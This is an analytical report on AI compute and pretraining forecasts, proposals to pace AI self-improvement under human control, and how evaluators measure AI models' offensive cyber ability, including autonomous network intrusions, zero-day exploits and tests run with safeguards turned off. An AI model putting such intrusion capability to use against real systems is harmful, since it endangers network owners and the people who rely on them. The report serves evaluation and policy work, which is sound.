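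Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, with no further gain from sparsity. The data shortfall would grow from 4.5-fold to 15-fold. Nesov estimates that, on a logarithmic scale, the overall gain would be about two-thirds as large as the gain from 2026 to 2028. That corresponds to roughly seven times the effective compute, which Nesov likens to the gap between Mythos 5 and a model halfway between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold per year until 2028 and just under twofold per year after that.

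Rising cost is one reason to expect the slowdown. In an earlier estimate, Nesov put the cost of the largest training system at $4-5 billion in 2024 and $22-35 billion in 2026. At that rate, the cost would reach $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing alone would provide about 2.2 times as much compute every two years, compared with 14 times at the earlier pace.

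### Whether better methods accumulate

Nesov's 20-fold figure includes no improvement in training methods apart from sparsity. Other forecasters often assume that such improvements, known as algorithmic progress, multiply effective compute by three or four every year. Over two years, that would add a factor of 9 to 16.

Nesov objects that many improvements don't build on one another. A farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after has not increased its fruit harvest a thousandfold. Similarly, a stricter filter for training text may help a small model but be useless for a larger one that needs all the text available. Nesov prefers direct comparisons, in which researchers train old and new designs on the same data. One such comparison found that improvements to the transformer, the standard design of language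 models, increased efficiency by a factor of five over six years, or about 1.3 per year. It covered only dense models, which excludes the gain from mixture-of-experts designs.

Others in the discussion replied that most of the important improvements, such as the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, still work at larger scales. They also pointed to measurements in which gains seemed to accumulate for at least three years. Nesov distrusts measurements that compare very different models indirectly, partly because developers of older models often chose a poor balance of size and data. Apparent gains can also vanish, as in one experiment where a change that seemed to save half the compute made no difference after the final stage of training.

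Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the two sources of progress separately. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gain from recipes is a factor of about 1.24 per year, close to the 1.3 in Nesov's example. If the two gains multiply, the combined factor is about 1.9 per year.

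These models were tiny. Each used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Nesov's figure for 2026, and was tested on fairly easy benchmarks. Nesov's objection also applies most strongly to data, which was the larger source of the gains. However, companies may have better methods than they publish. Moonshot AI claims a 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, about a year apart, which suggests faster progress at a much larger scale.

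The table combines Nesov's 20-fold increase with different rates of algorithmic progress. The last column gives the share of the total, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from Nesov's factors of compute, sparsity and data.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Over two years | Total effective compute, 2026 to 2028 | Share from Nesov's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 20x | 100% |
| 1.3x, from transformer improvements | 1.7x | 34x | 85% |
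| 1.9x, from Patel and Han | 3.5x | 71x | 70% |
| 3.5x, the middle of the common assumption | 12x | 245x | 54% |

The higher totals don't necessarily mean that the 2028 model will be stronger than Nesov expects. The gap between GPT-4o and Mythos 5 already includes about two years of algorithmic progress, so Nesov's comparison needs adjusting only if that progress speeds up or slows down from its rate in that period. The dispute matters more for estimating how much of the gain is due to hardware.

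### AI 2027 and research done by AI

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its hardware estimates, from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), are close to Nesov's but lead to a very different forecast.

Dean measures computing in H100 equivalents and expects the world's total to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold per year. This combines a 1.35-fold yearly gain from better chips with a 1.65-fold gain from higher production, which depends on HBM and advanced packaging. Dean expects makers to double their capacity each year but to lose part of the gain because taller memory stacks and newer packaging are harder to make. TrendForce's later forecast for 2027 is that HBM shipments will grow by 50 to 60 per cent, slightly less than Dean's 65 per cent for production.

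The leading company's share of the total also grows, so its compute increases 3.4-fold per year and uses about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as in Nesov's estimate. Nesov estimates that pretraining compute grows 3.9-fold per year from 2026 to 2028.

Dean and Nesov differ more in how they expect companies to use the chips. Dean expects that by late 2027 the leading company will use 35 per cent of its computing for research experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data, and only about 20 per cent for training runs. If training runs got that share, Nesov's 2028 run would have 2 gigawatts instead of 3, and pretraining compute would grow tenfold instead of 15-fold.

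Another 6 per cent would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean bases this part of the forecast on memory bandwidth, because the copies would spend most of their time in decode, and also assumes large efficiency gains by then and specialized inference chips. In this scenario, faster memory would directly speed up research, which would then produce better training methods. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate even if the number of chips grew no faster than before.

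The AI Futures Project has since replaced the fixed scenario with a model that estimates when AI will reach milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The original version of the model used METR's task lengths to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take. An update in mid-2026 moved the estimated dates slightly earlier.

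Nesov also thinks AI could improve itself before it matches human researchers in every respect. Much of AI research consists of trying changes and keeping what works, which a competent engineer can do without deep new ideas. One reply was that this process could speed up several kinds of improvement at once, but some of them might soon run out. A burst of progress would then not prove that the faster pace could last.

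### Signs of faster progress in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides some of the best evidence on this question. It contains the company's record of perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI that they had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026, and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous four years.

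*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for this change than AI speeding up AI research, though either could account for it. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems. A model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI had enough spare compute to follow it with larger runs within months. If gw is right, part of the rapid improvement was catching up and will not continue at the same rate.

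The faster fall in loss also didn't produce an equally sharp change in broader measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To explain the gap, METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't convert a fall in loss directly into a gain on the index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

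On Epoch AI's index, the pace of progress roughly doubled around the middle or end of 2024. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a thread begun in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), found that this change came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's progress sped up about as much in late 2025. Many people credit the first change to reinforcement learning for reasoning and the second to AI coding agents. But each company's pace doubled only once, so nostalgebraist suspects that both changes had the same cause, which reached Anthropic later. In that case, the 2025 change is weak evidence that AI has accelerated its own development.

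METR also published a graph of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. A larger model could explain the jump but not the faster progress after it.

Company leaders describe an acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, made partly by AI, could come as early as 2027. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing. These people have seen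 data that outsiders have not, but the public record still fits several explanations, including more chips, larger models, a backlog of human research and help from AI.

### The late-2025 forecast about OpenAI

In late 2025, Nesov predicted that OpenAI would be unable to serve a flagship model as large as its competitors' for most of the time until late 2028 or 2029. OpenAI then relied mainly on eight-GPU servers, which had far less memory than the systems Google and Anthropic could use. Nesov expected OpenAI to catch up for a while in 2026, once enough 72-GPU racks were running.

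Nesov expected OpenAI to then fall behind again. Google's Ironwood TPUs, which Anthropic would also use, come in groups with 50 terabytes of memory or more, enough for models with tens of trillions of parameters. He did not expect NVIDIA's competing system, Rubin Ultra, in large numbers until late 2028 or 2029. He assumed that OpenAI would not get gigawatts of TPUs or another alternative to NVIDIA's systems. His forecast covered only models offered to all users, so OpenAI could still release a larger one earlier at a high price or with strict usage limits.

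OpenAI's 2026 models are consistent with the predicted catch-up. Nesov guesses that GPT-5.5, from the first half of the year, may have used as much pretraining compute as Mythos 5, or that its base model would reach that level with further training for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) charts the perplexity of OpenAI's models over time, with rapid improvement in 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra near the end. gw infers from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

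None of this shows how large the models are. GPT-6.2 Astra could have more parameters than GPT-5.5, or the same number with better data and training. Nesov guesses that OpenAI's Astra 6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 are similar in size, which would mean that OpenAI had caught up, but his guess is not independent evidence that it has. Outsiders also can't tell whether a competitor's model is several times larger. OpenAI's strong results show that it could build a competitive model in 2026, but not that it could serve an equally large one.

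Another reason to doubt the second half of the forecast is that Nesov's 2026 estimate suggests OpenAI could keep up until 2028 without Rubin Ultra. In late 2025, Nesov mainly compared the amount of memory in each scale-up system. The 2026 estimate also accounts for memory speed, and it puts the serving limit for ordinary Rubin racks well above the model size developers are expected to want in 2027.

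### Deliberate delays

Developers can also choose to slow down even when their hardware is ready. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

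Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use any better methods it finds when the run begins. A company can lose its lead through a six-week delay without much change in when the industry as a whole reaches a given level of ability.

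A six-week delay also has a small effect in a forecast based on hardware. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth implied by Nesov's figures, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. Data centres continue to open during the delay, so a later model could make up the difference.

Waiting before using a finished model for research has a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Under this plan, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. The table shows Lifland's estimates of how much each wait would delay two milestones. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

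| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each model helps build the next. Gould and Bostock explain that even long waits delay progress by only a few months because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

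Pachocki suggested another kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other limits, partly because developers could manipulate the measure. Developers could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which doesn't count towards pretraining loss, or use the time to find better training methods.

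## How AI cyber attack ability is measured and how it grows with computing

Researchers directly test how well a model can break into computer systems by giving it security tasks in isolated environments, because a model that improves in general doesn't necessarily get better at this.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets outsiders do things the owner did not intend. An exploit is a method of using the flaw, often a short program. Attackers seldom get what they want with one exploit. In a multi-step intrusion, they gain access to one machine, use it to reach others, and continue until they can steal data or control important equipment.

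Narrow tasks cover one part of an intrusion. Many come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Researchers test a whole intrusion on a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines.

### Fitting a time horizon

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of security task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* adapts the method from METR's work on software tasks.

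Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, preferably by timing one. They then run the model on all the tasks and record its successes and failures. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write this curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 3.2 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 48 minutes, so horizons at different success rates are not comparable.

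The fit needs tasks of very different lengths, because old models fail nearly all the long ones and new models complete nearly all the short ones. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take less than a minute to competition problems that take hours.

### The Lyptus study

The AI safety organization Lyptus Research applied this method to models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 (both early 2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the study included 291 tasks for which ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates.

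The 50 per cent horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the two newest models seven years later, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GLM-5, the newest downloadable model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed models, or one doubling at the recent rate.

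The tasks came from seven benchmarks. The table uses the lengths listed in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Terminal commands | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Terminal commands from plain English | 9.5 seconds | 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Beginners' competition problems | 4.5 minutes | 41 minutes |
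| NYU-CTF | University competition problems | 35 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | Professional competition problems | 37 minutes | 6.3 hours |
| CVEBench | Known vulnerabilities in real software | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Memory errors in real software | 2.8 hours | 6.5 hours |

Competition problems and known vulnerabilities often have published solutions, which may be in a model's pretraining data. Developers can also train models on similar problems with reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. Both kinds of training would lengthen the measured horizon more than they improve the model's ability to attack unfamiliar systems, and the doubling time doesn't correct for either.

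Memorization can't explain all of the progress, however. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, or vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Some were in widely used software and mobile devices.

### The UK institute's doubling times

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons with its own set of narrow tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the horizon at 80 per cent success. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

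In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The table compares these figures with Lyptus's and with AISI's reading of METR's results for software tasks. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3x |
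| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8x |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9x |
| METR, software tasks, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2x |

AISI checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because AISI had estimated 8 months three months earlier.

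Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the leading models of its time, the 4.7-month trend would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 40 to 45 minutes by April. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or were exceptions.

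It could not give them a precise horizon either. The method finds the point where success starts to fall, but these models rarely failed even on the longest tasks, which take up to 12 hours, so the error bars extend very far upwards. The estimates also depend on six tasks, for which AISI has few human timings, and a different six might have been much harder for the models. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

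The newest results, from December 2026, come from a cyber range and don't convert into a doubling time. Forecasters who extend the 4.7-month trend are therefore using an estimate that predates the largest jump in the data.

### Attacks on whole networks

A long time horizon on narrow tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a whole intrusion. GPT-5.3 Codex, which had a three-hour horizon in the Lyptus study, completed none of the multi-step scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. It did well on clearly defined tasks, but worse when it had to coordinate a long series of steps or make decisions under time pressure. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks published in June, found similar weaknesses in other leading systems. Their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

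AISI's early ranges were small networks without defenders, where the model started with access to one machine. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step range called The Last Ones. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

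AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed it in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

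| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected this range to hold for a lot longer.

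GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. Its true success rate is very likely above 78 per cent. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

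### More tokens, more completed tasks

Hardware affects these results most directly through the token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt. With more tokens, the model can test more ideas, recover from mistakes and follow longer chains of steps.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how AISI and Irregular measured the effect together, using narrow tasks from their private collections. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or rounds of action. Both condensed the record of earlier work to fit within the text the model can read at once. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. The models could solve about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

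The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens.

AISI derived this rule from narrow tasks. For The Last Ones, it plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million per attempt. Recent models gained the most from large token budgets, and AISI thinks they would probably have completed more steps with more tokens. METR's results suggest that large token budgets may help less with some kinds of software task.

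The Lyptus study found an even larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, this fivefold increase in tokens is equivalent to ten months of progress.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the budget. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the model reran only the tasks it had failed, so it had a second chance as well as more tokens. With the simple curve above, a *k* of 1 and independent attempts, a second try at the old budget would alone raise the horizon to 7.5 hours. The real effect of a retry is smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. The new horizon is also an extrapolation, since the longest listed task takes 6.8 hours.

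### What a threefold fall in token cost buys

Better memory and faster links help make tokens cheaper. Ibarra and colleagues, for example, estimated that at 200 tokens per second, output from a Rubin rack costs a third as much as output from a GB200. With cheaper tokens, an attacker could spend less on each attempt, make each attempt longer or make more attempts.

In AISI's illustration, a model completes 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Under the logarithmic rule, it would complete 17.5 per cent with 10 million. The table shows what an attacker who could previously afford 10 million tokens might do if the price per token fell to a third.

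| Use of the money | Total tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the old price | 10 million | 17.5% |
| One attempt at the new price, for a third of the money | 10 million | 17.5% |
| One longer attempt | 30 million | 26% |
| Three separate attempts | 30 million | Up to 44% |

Three separate attempts would be best if each had an independent chance of success. A single longer attempt is better if the model keeps failing for the same reason or the task takes more than 10 million tokens. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In tests on difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded, and later rose as the model spent tokens on attempts that were already hopeless.

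The benefit appears larger in the Lyptus figures. If the horizon grows smoothly with the token budget, tripling the budget would raise GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to about 7 hours, equivalent to nearly seven months of progress. This estimate is optimistic because of the retries.

For a single valuable target, cost is already a minor obstacle. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Cheaper tokens matter more to someone who attacks many targets. Attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would take $168,000, or $56,000 if tokens were a third of the price.

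Better models can bring similar savings without better hardware. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's even at the same price per token, so the newer model must have used fewer tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, judging by their median runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper because it finished sooner. The published times do not show whether it produced output faster, needed fewer steps, or both.

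The doubling times leave out almost all of the effect of cheaper tokens. AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, whatever they cost, to keep the results comparable, but an attacker's budget is in money. The length of task an attacker can afford on a fixed budget grows faster than the measured horizon if token prices fall, and more slowly if the best models are larger and cost more per token.

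### Speed when someone is defending

More chips mainly let an attacker run more attempts at once, while faster output shortens each one. Suppose that, to complete an intrusion, an AI model must write 2 million tokens one after another and wait two hours for programs to run. The intrusion would last about 30 hours at 20 tokens per second, 9 hours at 80 and 4 hours at 300. A security team that noticed the attack at the start and cut off access after six hours would stop the two slower versions but not the fastest.

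The same is true of Zero Energy, where a team that needed a full day to respond would have interrupted GPT-6 Astra's median run but would have been more than eight hours too late for GPT-6.2 Astra's. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organizations after the test to install security updates within hours. In a November post quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), the agency had already described speed, persistence and low cost as what was new about recent AI-driven attacks, which used familiar weaknesses and common tools.

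How much time defenders have is harder to measure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that there is no common measure of the speed of attack and defence, so researchers can't yet calculate how much an attacker gains from a faster model. Defenders can use faster models too. In one real incident, AI cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from days to hours.

Most tests leave out defenders, so they measure whether a model can find a way into a system but not whether anyone would stop it. *AgentCyberRange* found that models under defensive pressure could disguise some of their attacks but still left warning signs, which nobody would act on in an undefended range. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* makes a related criticism, that capture-the-flag tests leave out the help AI gives defenders.

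*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents defending simulated networks against other AI agents. The attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 per cent of the time with them. On one network of about 15 machines, a defender running Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes, with no machines compromised. On a company network of about 20 machines, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent, but did not stop the attack.

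These experiments used models from before the jump in April 2026, and later models might be better at both attack and defence. The defenders also had the same general instructions on every network. AISI said in its report on time horizons that it was developing ranges with active defences, but Zero Energy's results came from a network where the models could take 15 or 40 hours without anyone responding.

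## Whether larger models caused the 2026 jump in cyber ability

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether better hardware leads to stronger cyber attack ability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, as systems with enough memory for much larger models were coming into wide use. It beat the earlier trend on security tasks by a wide margin. If its larger size caused that jump, and new hardware made that size practical, forecasters could expect similar jumps as memory improves. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so outsiders have to infer it.

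### What Mythos Preview could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability and let it work alone. It found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that focuses on security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

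Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of an affected server. A security company had earlier used Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack.

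The gap between the two models was much larger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. On about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

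The Firefox figure makes the model look more versatile than it was. Anthropic found that nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. Across both versions of the test, with and without those two bugs, Mythos Preview used four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

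Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for each ability separately. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

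The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 major organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools.

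Older models could also recognise some of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could do so, though it had shown them the relevant code and given them hints. The security company Semgrep gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whole files without hints, and neither model found either of the two flaws it tested. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview is better at this mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The jump in 2026 was therefore mostly in the ability to exploit flaws.

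### The case for size

Nesov estimated that Mythos Preview has about 10 trillion total parameters, based partly on the hardware Anthropic could use. Amazon's Trainium2 racks have 6 terabytes of HBM, which suits a model of about 3 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, and Nesov guessed that Opus 4 was about that size. Anthropic was due to receive a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood TPUs during 2026. Each pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips has almost 1,800 terabytes of memory, so a model several times larger than Opus 4 would have been practical. Nesov's estimate of Anthropic's pretraining compute suggests a similar size.

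This estimate assumes that Anthropic chose the model's size to suit its hardware, so it isn't evidence that hardware determined the size.

Anthropic's prices are consistent with Mythos 5 being a larger model than Opus 5. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Opus 5 costs half as much. But the cost of running a model depends more on its active parameters than on its total parameters, and Anthropic can charge more for a model with no close rival.

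The restricted release is weaker evidence. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, saying it wanted defenders to benefit before attackers had similar tools. That reason is enough to explain the restriction. Nesov suggested that a shortage of suitable hardware might have been another reason, since running the model without the new TPUs could cost at least twice as much. But partners could also use it through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which don't use TPUs, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June.

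### An estimate from what the model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size without assumptions about hardware. It tests obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, because a model has to store them and can't work them out as it would the answer to a logic puzzle. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and fitted a line to the results of 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

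Fable 5 scored 80.5 per cent, which corresponds to about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. This estimate is relevant to Mythos Preview because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5 as an update of Mythos Preview.

The true figure could well be higher. Models that decline to answer when unsure lose points, so Li treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Li's formula would put Fable 5 at 10 trillion parameters if it had answered about 7 per cent more of the questions correctly. The method gives 689 billion for Grok 4.20, fairly close to the 500 billion Elon Musk has stated.

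New hardware would have been important for a model with 10 trillion parameters but unnecessary for one with 3.5 trillion. At 4 bits each, 3.5 trillion parameters take up 1.75 terabytes, which would leave plenty of room for KV caches on the Amazon racks Anthropic already had. Ten trillion would take up 5 of a rack's 6 terabytes.

The estimates also allow a rough comparison of model size with cyber ability. CyberGym, the benchmark in the third column, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The last column shows how many programs each model took over in Anthropic's test of open-source software.

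| Model | Li's size estimate | CyberGym score | Programs fully controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 trillion | 65% | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 67% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 3.5 trillion (from Fable 5) | 83% | 10 |

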